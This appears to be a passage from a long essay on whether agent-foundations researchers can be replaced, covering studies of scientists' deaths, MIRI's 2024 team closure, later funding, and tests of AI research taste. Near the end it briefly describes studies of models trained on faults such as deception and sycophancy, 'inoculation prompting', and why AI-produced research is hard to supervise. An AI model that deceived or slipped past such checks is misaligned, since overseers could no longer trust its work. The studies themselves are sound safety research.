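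Azoulay and colleagues conclude from the pattern of losses that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas for their collaborators. Collaborators who worked on similar topics lost more than those whose work was further away. Those whose star had controlled access to grants or stood at the centre of a large network did not lose more than others. Close and recent collaborators did not lose significantly more either, although they should have if the star had mainly supplied a skill that a current project needed. These findings support the view that judgement about a subject can be hard to replace, though the study cannot show whether the collaborators had lost the star's taste, knowledge or criticism.

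*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, appears to show the opposite. It examined the subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists were publishing before their early deaths. It defined each subfield by the similarity between articles, and compared it with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these newcomers drew on different earlier research.

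Both results can be true because they concern different people. For example, a subfield might produce 100 papers a year apart from the star's own, 20 by collaborators and 80 by others. If the star dies and the collaborators then write 16 a year and the others about 86, the total rises slightly even though the collaborators publish less. The collaborators' output across all topics also falls by less than their output in the subfield, since some of them move to other topics.

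The 2019 study's explanation is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Even after the leader's death, they mostly stayed out where the leader's allies still controlled funding and publication, or where researchers in the subfield thought very much alike.

The second study shows that the subfields remained active, but not that the newcomers found what the stars would have found, since they brought their own ideas. It is therefore weaker evidence of replaceability than people often assume. Under the earlier definition, which requires others to produce the same results, the stars could have been quite irreplaceable even though their subfields did very well without them.

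### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger and crueller loss, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, which began in 1933. Within about a year, German universities lost between 13% and 18% of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Some departments lost nobody and others lost more than half their staff, so Waldinger could compare them.

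In a 2012 paper, Waldinger found no effect on the productivity of colleagues who stayed in the same department, even when they had lost very distinguished scientists. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding that closeness in ideas matters more than physical closeness. But Waldinger's 2010 study of mathematics doctoral students found that a one standard deviation drop in the quality of a department's faculty lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10.

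In a third paper, from 2016, Waldinger followed whole departments until 1980 and compared the effects of the dismissals with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing after the war, but the effect of losing scientists lasted for decades, partly because weakened departments hired less able replacements.

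Science as a whole lost less than Germany did, because many of the dismissed scientists continued to work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the refugees' fields of chemistry, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came mainly from inventors new to those fields. Researchers who move somewhere with money and students can therefore make themselves easier to replace later.

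### From large sciences to a very small one

All these scientists worked in established fields with regular funding, journals and many trained competitors. Agent foundations has much less of each, and these differences have mixed implications for how replaceable its researchers are.

The lack of competitors in alignment theory makes losing a leading researcher worse. Outsiders could enter a dead biologist's subfield because thousands of them already had laboratories and could apply for the same grants. Someone who wants to take over a question about embedded agency usually has to find a salary first. A death in biomedicine also frees journal space and grant money that other researchers can use. When a nonprofit ends a research programme, its donors may move the money to something else.

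In a small field, a larger share of people are also close to any leading group. If the effects are as large as the 2019 study found, the rest of the field publishes more after losing a star only if the star's collaborators write less than about 29% of the papers. In agent foundations, MIRI's staff, former staff and regular collaborators have probably written more than that. Even if outsiders responded as strongly as they did in biology, their extra papers would probably not make up for the drop in collaborators' output.

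Waldinger's findings on students suggest that the greatest damage from losing leading scientists may come later. Germany had many mathematics departments, so a student could, at least in principle, leave a damaged one for another, but a newcomer to agent foundations has only a handful of possible mentors. The comparison assumes that these mentors have something useful to teach, which the German professors had demonstrated and alignment theorists mostly have not.

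That difference in track record, however, is also a reason to expect a smaller loss. Azoulay and colleagues found larger effects for the most heavily cited stars, and every star in the sample had already succeeded by the standards of a field with good feedback. If a theory group has only ordinary taste, its disappearance should do much less harm. If its reputation has been discouraging rivals, as the biologists' apparently did, newcomers might do better without it. But there is little sign of rivals waiting to enter, and MIRI's pessimism may have put some of them off.

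A theorist's work is also easier to move than a biologist's because it needs no animals or microscopes, and Waldinger's comparison suggests that people matter much more than buildings. A group whose members find other salaries should therefore suffer less than these studies of scientists' deaths suggest. Its situation would be closer to that of the émigré chemists, but they did well in a country with a large chemical industry, and an independent theorist may have no students or colleagues nearby.

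The lack of outsiders seems the most important difference from biology for questions studied only in agent foundations. If the current researchers stop working on those questions, the recovery that biologists saw is unlikely. In decision theory and program equilibrium, philosophers and game theorists provide some outside competition, and the dates above show that they have sometimes reached results first.

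Merton's argument about duplication gives funders a reason to act before a field loses a leading scientist. He thought that paying several groups to work on the same basic problem was often far from wasteful, because it raises the chance that someone solves it and that others notice the solution. Biology usually has a second group already, but in agent foundations a funder would probably have to create one and decide whether it should pursue the first group's questions or be free to replace them with its own.

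## What happened after MIRI closed its agent foundations team

The agent foundations team, the best-known group in alignment theory, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Enough time has passed to see where several of its researchers went and who else now works on similar questions.

### MIRI's reasons

MIRI announced the closure in its *June 2024 Newsletter* on 14 June, about two weeks before the team left. According to the newsletter's *MIRI updates* section, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time and turned to other priorities. MIRI still described some of the team's work as "stellar".

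When MIRI closed the team, Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that the research would succeed in time, whoever did it. Soares had said in 2016 that MIRI might matter less if others would do the work, but MIRI did not claim that anyone would. In the earlier model, losing even irreplaceable researchers matters less when little time is left. MIRI's decision is therefore almost no evidence about whether others could replace the team, and little evidence about the team's taste, since a group with excellent taste can still run out of time.

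MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives a project's donations and handles its paperwork, while the project raises its own money and largely runs itself. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but didn't give a reason.

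Fiscal sponsorship would have cost MIRI little money, so pessimism about results does not fully explain why its leaders rejected it. They may have wanted to concentrate on their public campaign to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Some of the researchers may also have preferred to leave an organisation whose leaders had lost hope in their work, especially if they wanted to raise money from donors who disliked MIRI's politics. But sponsorship would have given the researchers a shared organisation while they looked for donors. Without it, they had to find their own salaries, and no new organisation was ready for them.

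### Where the researchers went

The newsletter names only Scott Garrabrant, the main author of logical induction, as a member of the team. Abram Demski was clearly another, because he lost his job when the team closed. Sam Eisenstat was probably a member too. MIRI hired him from Google as a research fellow (MIRI 2017), and a later MIRI staff page describes his work on logical uncertainty and the foundations of reasoning.

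When Demski posted *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August 2024, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. His research had slowed even before the team closed, because dealing with MIRI's decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job-hunting had taken up more. Several people, including some at MIRI, had told him to continue roughly the same work, and he intended to.

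In the meantime he asked readers to support him by monthly subscription, at first offering levels up to $50. One reader suggested adding a $10,000 level, which would pay a full researcher's salary and equal 200 subscriptions at $50. After readers told him to ask for more, he added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it.

Demski planned to focus on "tiling agents", a research programme about when an agent that can change itself will keep certain properties. Suppose an honest AI system can redesign itself to be more intelligent. It cannot predict everything its successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust that the successor will be honest too. People deciding whether to trust an advanced AI have a similar problem. The paper on updateless decision theory that he presented at ILIAD a year later is a result in this programme.

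Demski also hoped to publish more and to hold some of his research calls in public now that he had left MIRI. MIRI had kept some of its research secret, and he had come to believe that this slowed the work considerably because secret research gets no outside feedback. Some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, leaving removed an obstacle to his research. Open work should also be easier for other people to continue.

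Garrabrant and Eisenstat also kept producing theory. In late 2024, they and several co-authors released a paper on factored space models, which extend Garrabrant's earlier work on causality, though they must have done much of that research before the closure. Eisenstat has since developed condensation, a theory of how minds form concepts.

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, had also worked with MIRI's support, but she does not seem to have been on the team that closed. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in the middle of that year that its infra-Bayesian research was continuing but would separate from ALTER. Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

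All these people stayed in the subject, but this is partly because people who keep publishing are the easiest to trace. MIRI's announcement did not list the other members. If one of them had taken a job at a software company, the public record of agent foundations would look much the same.

### AFFINE and the money in between

A nonprofit called the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) tried to replace part of the support MIRI had withdrawn. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members of the team. In 2025 the fund recommended two grants to AFFINE, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for "algorithm design". At $10,000 per researcher per month, the grants together would pay for about two years of one researcher's work.

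Individual researchers, some of whom had never been on MIRI's team, did rather better. The table shows what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in the same round for people and groups close to agent foundations.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| AFFINE, two grants | $244,000 |
| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | $230,000 |
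| James Payor, an independent researcher | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |

These add up to about $1.7 million, or 5% of the round. The fund recommended almost as much for MIRI alone, although most of that amount depended on other donors matching it. So agent foundations still received money, but it now went to several separate projects, each of which had to persuade the fund of its value.

MIRI was to receive half of Eisenstat's grant, the largest in the table, on behalf of his programme, even though its leaders had decided a year earlier against sponsoring the whole team. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six people evaluating applications on the fund's main track, which accounted for $251,000 of Eisenstat's grant and $43,000 of AFFINE's. The fund does not publish each evaluator's figures, so outsiders can't tell whether either man supported the research MIRI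 had stopped funding.

AFFINE then shifted towards training newcomers. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, had been a research fellow in 2024 under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI researcher. In AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the organisers asked for $179,520 to run a seminar and up to about $1.6 million to follow it with 11 months of paid research for around ten of the participants. They estimated that a bare version of this fellowship, for $60,000 more than the seminar, would provide 70% of the full programme's value, though one of them later thought this too optimistic. Demski publicly supported the application, writing that he knew two of the organisers and had "some trust in their taste".

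A private donor paid for the seminar, which AFFINE held that spring. The fellowship was harder to fund, and a few weeks after the seminar AFFINE was still saying it would like to start a longer one. Its core team was asking for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. AFFINE had scheduled a second seminar for January and hoped eventually to become a hub to help new research organisations get started. By then it was mostly trying to produce new researchers, and the former MIRI staff still needed an employer.

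### A new team at Resolution

They found one in the summer of 2026. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematics to how neural networks learn, had founded an organisation called Sequent in June, soon renamed Resolution. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) quotes their explanation that "alignment is not on track". The founders set up Resolution to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once. Any of these might fail, but they hoped at least one would give people good reason to trust a very capable AI before anyone builds it.

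In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the members as Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and himself. The team intends to continue "in the spirit of" MIRI's team. Its first projects include building on Eisenstat's condensation, continuing Demski's work on trust, and looking for better foundations for game theory. Gillen still recommends *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant wrote years before the closure, as the best explanation of why most of this matters.

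Gillen has much the same doubts as MIRI's leaders. He thinks the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and he generally puts a higher priority on delaying superintelligence. But he still sees value in working steadily on what alignment will require. The team joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, although Gillen is unsure how much it will help and does not want the move taken as an endorsement of everything Resolution does. So the theorists who carried on did not need to be more optimistic about timing than the people who closed their team.

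The new employer has far more money than AFFINE ever had. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a commitment of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive told Pirate Wires, in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), that the grant was Coefficient's largest for technical AI safety. The grant supports the whole organisation, so it does not show that Coefficient has changed its mind about agent foundations since its unfavourable 2016 review of MIRI's papers.

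The earlier model gives some idea of what the two years between employers might have cost. Suppose the five researchers in its concentrated case work at half their usual rate for two years and then recover completely. The chance that somebody finds the result within *T* years, for *T* of two or more, becomes

1 − e^(−(0.2*T* − 0.18))

Over ten years the chance is 0.838, compared with 0.865 without the disruption and 0.181 if the five had left for good. Over three years, the disruption lowers the chance from 0.451 to 0.343. A temporary interruption therefore does little harm when there is plenty of time, but a fair amount when only a few years are left. Nobody has measured how much output the real researchers lost, and it may have been less than half.

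The arrangement has brought back one of the old risks, because several of the field's best-known theorists depend on a single organisation. Resolution has only one funder so far, though it hopes to find others. The team also plans to recruit more experienced researchers and, later, interns and junior staff, who could learn enough to carry on if the senior members left.

### A field that was already spreading

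Agent foundations had begun to grow beyond MIRI before the closure. In a written dialogue in November 2023, field-builders mattmacdermott, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel discussed how they would strengthen it. They used "agent foundations" to mean more than what Ammann called "old-school MIRI type" work, which draws mainly on logic and decision theory. She thought the field was already producing a wider range of approaches and wanted more. She argued that researchers should approach the same questions from several directions and compare what they find, because nobody knows in advance which details of agency a theory can safely ignore.

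mattmacdermott wanted to know whether the field should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like an ordinary academic subject. He thought useful mathematics of agency might well be within reach, because people had spent so few hours looking for it that their failure so far was weak evidence against it. He suggested a reversal of programmes like MATS, in which a junior person who knew the alignment literature would work as an assistant to a senior academic in, say, information theory. The academic would supply the expertise, and the junior partner would point out problems that are obvious to people in alignment but easy for a newcomer to miss. He also complained that there was no good introduction to send such academics.

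Gietelink Oldenziel believes that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods and are hard for outsiders to understand. Such a group may have solved three parts of a problem and have nothing to show because it is stuck on the fourth. This view makes a group like MIRI's look more important. But he warned that many people who claim such expertise are mistaken or worse, and concluded that funders should bet on a wide range of groups.

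Much of what they hoped for has happened since. Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise the first ILIAD conference, which opened two months after MIRI's team left. The organisation behind it, Iliad, is now an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It ran an intensive course in London in April 2026 and has announced three more groups of fellows to start before the end of the year. It selects applicants largely on mathematical ability.

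Iliad's smaller conferences are closer to MIRI's old subject. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad said it expected about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University from 2 to 6 March 2026 for the third conference in a series on the mathematics of agency. The topics included decision theory and logical induction, both central to MIRI's research, and also causality and learning theory, which have large academic communities.

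Other groups work on related questions. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit founded before MIRI closed its team, set out to solve alignment with formal mathematics and expected significant progress within "months to years". By 2026, two of its people were helping to run AFFINE. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail. Timaeus grew out of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of learning and was little influenced by MIRI, yet its researchers helped to found the organisation that has hired three of MIRI's former staff.

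### Continuity, loss or new entry

The closure may have changed very little. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat kept working on the questions they had studied at MIRI, and two years later they were colleagues again. The closure may therefore have dispersed researchers without ending their work, which, judging by the model, is much less harmful than researchers leaving the subject. Because the three were still doing their own work, the closure did not test whether anyone else could have done it.

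Someone who thinks having a shared organization mattered could reply that the field lost two years of close collaboration while AI was advancing fast. If Gietelink Oldenziel is right about pockets of expertise, a group that breaks up may lose unfinished ideas that no member could develop alone. The researchers came back together when they had the chance, which suggests they missed working as a team. But Resolution pays well above what nonprofits usually offer, so they might have joined it even if they had worked well apart.

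A third possibility is that MIRI's retreat made room for others, as the deaths of leading biologists seem to have done in their subfields. Iliad and AFFINE have become more prominent since 2024. But the first ILIAD conference came only two months after the closure, so it was almost certainly not planned in response, and Orthogonal and the approaches Ammann described were older still. MIRI's retreat was also gradual, and had begun by 2020, when Soares admitted that its unpublished research had largely failed. Many of the newcomers also don't behave like rivals who had been waiting for MIRI to leave. AFFINE invited Demski to teach, and Resolution took in his old team.

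All three could be partly true, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed. To estimate the closure's effect, we would need to know what would have happened to the field if MIRI had kept the team. Suppose agent foundations grew from 20 researchers to 30 after the closure. If similar areas of alignment theory doubled in the same period, agent foundations would probably have reached 40 without the closure, ten more than it did. If similar areas did not grow at all, the closure may have added ten. Nobody has made this comparison, and AI safety as a whole was expanding rapidly. Azoulay and colleagues had hundreds of biological subfields to compare, but alignment theory has perhaps a handful of comparable groups, and they differ in almost every other way.

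Even a good comparison of headcounts might not show whether the field had gained or lost much insight. Suppose all 35 places at Carnegie Mellon went to newcomers. If researchers contribute equally, as in one version of the earlier model, the newcomers would add seven times what the field lost when five people left. In the version where five people account for most of the progress, 35 newcomers working at the ordinary rate would add only about a quarter of what the five had contributed. Funding has the same limitation, since Resolution's grant shows how much Coefficient is willing to spend but not what the theorists will discover.

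Results would be better evidence, but there are few so far. Gillen lists the achievements his team wants to build on, including logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, and every line of work on the list began before the closure. But the list is meant to describe the tradition around MIRI, so it leaves out newer approaches such as Timaeus's, and two years is a short time for this kind of research. If newcomers solved a problem that both the former MIRI researchers and their rivals consider important, that would be much stronger evidence than another well-attended conference that the field can replace its leading group.

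## Whether AI systems could supply the missing judgement

AI systems might take over from scarce theorists before anybody has trained enough people. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests running many thousands of parallel copies of future systems that are about as productive as a top researcher at a leading AI company. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, similarly think that once models can do this work as well as human experts, AI output might "dwarf" what people produce without AI. If such a system had good research taste, the taste would be neither rare nor hard to pass on, because anyone with the program and enough computers could copy it, and the copies would not need journals or university posts.

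The organisers of AFFINE's seminar expect almost the opposite. They argue that models improve fastest in areas such as programming and technical mathematics, where answers can be checked quickly and developers can therefore reward good work in training, and that nobody can score a new way of thinking about agency in this way. They also think it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that one couldn't do oneself. They conclude that progress will come to depend on the few people who understand the problem, and that finding the right questions will be the decisive skill. AFFINE teaches this skill, so its organisers have an interest in the conclusion.

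The earlier model shows how much this disagreement matters. In its concentrated case, five researchers account for 0.18 of a total rate of 0.2. Suppose proofs and calculations take half of a theorist's time, and AI does them almost instantly. She can then work twice as fast, but if she chooses poor questions, she may only get useless answers sooner. The table shows the chance of finding the result within ten years.

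| What AI does | With the five | Without them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.865 | 0.181 | 0.684 |
| Doubles the rate of the five only | 0.978 | 0.181 | 0.797 |
| Doubles everyone's rate | 0.982 | 0.330 | 0.652 |
| Finds results by itself at a rate of 0.2 | 0.982 | 0.889 | 0.093 |

The five become harder to replace if AI helps only people who already choose questions well, as AFFINE's argument implies, but quite easy to replace if AI can choose questions as well as the whole field does.

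### Three tasks in one discovery

Theoretical research can involve choosing among questions that people have already stated, finding a new way to state a problem, and proving a result that has already been stated. Logical induction required all three. Researchers had to decide that the probabilities of unproved statements were worth studying, think of treating them as market prices, and prove the theorems. An AI system might be excellent at proving theorems but useless for the other two tasks.

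### Proving a stated result

AI has improved very quickly at proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. By August, OpenAI had presented ten results on long-standing open problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

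On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

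Independent mathematicians have not yet checked most of this. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

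Nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate either. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, but OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish and kept its prompts private. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them.

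Even allowing for many errors, this would be far more than any model could do a year earlier. It suggests that AI could soon do many of the proofs in agent foundations, which are often less elaborate than these. Abram Demski already finds AI useful. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), he wrote that he got "garbage" when he tried to discuss technical safety work with language models. In 2026 he told AFFINE's organisers that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could now keep making progress with it. This is one person's impression, but he does this kind of theory and had been unimpressed before.

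The mathematician Terence Tao expects people and AI to divide the work much as AFFINE does. Willison (2026) quotes an account of what Tao calls "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Faster proofs could also improve people's taste. Theorists get little feedback on their choices, but someone who can learn within hours that a definition leads nowhere can try many more definitions.

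### Improving a score that people have chosen

AI systems can also invent methods when someone else has decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Opus 4.8 ten known faults of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them on several benchmarks and shared the results. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

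For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, producing 30 ideas across seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that didn't, so the humans' sense of direction added no measurable benefit.

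The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only through measurement noise, the best would still appear more than two and a half standard deviations above average. The agents also needed little taste about which problem mattered, because people had chosen the faults and built the benchmarks. Alex Altair's research on what optimisation is consists mostly of finding the equivalent of the benchmark.

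### Choosing among stated questions

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

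Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all 19 models in the comparison had guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. However, in two versions of the test, Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but this fault looks fixable. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, their scores rose by 17 percentage points when the testers removed the question.

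Models do much better at judging arguments, and the evidence here is more closely related to agent foundations. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests. In the most heavily weighted one, models rate objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where 0 represents guessing and Cooper and colleagues think about 91 is the highest realistic score. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Another of the tests has 407 questions about decisions in which somebody predicts the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. These questions resemble the puzzles behind MIRI's decision theory, and Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

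The two sets of results are compatible, because judging a proposal requires guessing what the research will find, whereas someone judging an objection can read the whole argument. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of their researchers' disagreements to different expectations about what research would find, such as how widely a technique would work. The 407 questions also have agreed answers, and a model that can identify what each decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem may be unable to identify which puzzle a theorist should study next.

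Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) warn in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that models may do well on the test of objections by noticing style, since the long objections that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic helped to create both *TASTE* and the index, and its models lead both.

### Finding a new way to state a problem

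Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a model can do what Garrabrant did when he turned a vague question about probability into one about traders. The closest studies give models some of the framing and ask them to supply the rest.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents built on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

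The agents first proposed research directions much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious aims. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that people later found, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. So they were worst at recognising what would count as an answer and when to start again, which are parts of research taste.

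This is a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Still, a second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests a smaller step. A model is given the main finding of a paper, without the follow-up experiments, and makes up to 64 guesses at what they were. For one of the four papers, the models between them guessed all eight hidden experiments. For another, they guessed only two of seven. The other five concerned "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell a model to behave badly during training so that it will not behave badly when the instruction is absent. None of the models connected the paper's finding to this technique. When the testers revealed one of these experiments,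 the models sometimes guessed a closely related one but missed the deeper ones.

A critic of the test notes that it used few papers and small samples, and suspects that better prompting would help. The models' proposals that failed to match also weren't necessarily bad. Some seemed quite reasonable, such as asking somebody without access to the training data to find what triggers the bad behaviour.

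A larger test has a similar limitation. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 152 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for talks. The agent was given each paper's references and general direction and asked for the research idea. Its best idea for each paper scored an average of 0.29 out of 1 for how well it matched the human one. The agent often recovered the broad problem but rarely the method. It did better at designing experiments for a given idea (0.36) and at writing up given findings (0.65). The study used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that the papers would not be in its training data, and left out purely theoretical work.

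They also found that 78.4% of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the references. Scientific American similarly noted that the key step in a recent mathematical result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because logical induction also combined existing ideas that nobody else had put together. A system that tried millions of combinations might find the next such idea, but somebody would have to notice which combination mattered.

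### From measurable tasks to unfinished theory

Success at proofs is poor evidence that models will soon choose good questions, because the two abilities have diverged over the past year. Baig and colleagues tested models released between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, when AI was making rapid progress in mathematics, and nearly all of them did no better than chance at choosing between proposals. Stronger models did not clearly do better at guessing hidden experiments either. Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5, a larger model, on all four papers.

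Concluding that models will remain poor at this would be just as rash. Demski's 2024 complaint was out of date within about two years. The rise in scores for judging arguments matters especially because it shows that models can improve at work that no computer can check. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores on their test of objections to approach the maximum in about a year. Tests that compare models with people are also biased, because a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, just as a model with worse taste would.

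AI can also speed up research a good deal before it has any taste. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models expects better tools alone to make a partly conceptual project three to five times as fast as a year earlier. But the researcher's team spends much of its time running experiments on small models, which Altair does not do.

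When AI learns to choose research questions matters as much as whether it does. Suppose the AI system in the last row of the table arrives only after five years. The chance of success within ten years is then 0.950 with the five researchers and 0.699 without them, a loss of 0.251. If the system arrives only when people need the result, it does not replace any of the researchers. A funder who is unsure when AI will learn to choose questions therefore has a reason to keep a talented group together.

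### Who could check an AI system's judgement

If an AI system claimed to have found the right definition of an agent, anyone could check its theorems by computer, but few people could judge whether the definition was good, and they might disagree. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed about pairs of proposals only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among those who felt strongly confident, and to 77% after further filtering. Those proposals were for experiments, which give better feedback than theoretical work does.

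*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI research will be harder to check than human research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so agreement among many copies may be little better evidence than one copy's answer. The paper includes choosing research directions among the important tasks that are hard to supervise.

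AI systems could also make good ideas harder to pick out by producing many more bad ones. Suppose an expert recognises 80% of good ideas and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. If one human idea in 20 is good, about 46% of the ideas she accepts will be good. If an AI system produces thousands of ideas and one in 1,000 is good, that share falls to under 2% with the same error rates. AFFINE's organisers are right that such a system would increase the need for people with taste, unless it could also do most of the sorting.

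Developers could train an AI system to judge as a particular expert does. Emery Cooper, a researcher who works on conceptual questions, rated nearly all the objections in the index's main test, so a high score there mostly means agreeing with her. If this worked for theorists, it would weaken the claim that taste is hard to pass on, since a group that closed could leave behind a model that judges as its members did. But the model would reproduce bad taste as faithfully as good. Current models also seem to learn the wrong thing from examples. When Baig and colleagues showed them researchers' earlier choices, the models often only identified which techniques each researcher liked.

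An AI system's record would at least be much quicker to collect than a person's. If each small project took three hours, the system could finish 70 in nine days, while the theorist in the earlier example needed 140 years. This only helps if the observer can tell which projects succeeded. A computer can often check a proof, but to show that a new definition is successful, the system would have to use it to solve problems that rival researchers already care about, as Thomas Kwa recommends for people.

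Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI reliable where people are poor judges. Developers could train it on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but the evidence on taste leaves this in doubt. They could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. This works well for a long proof, but it is less clear how to divide up the question of whether a rolling ball should count as optimising.
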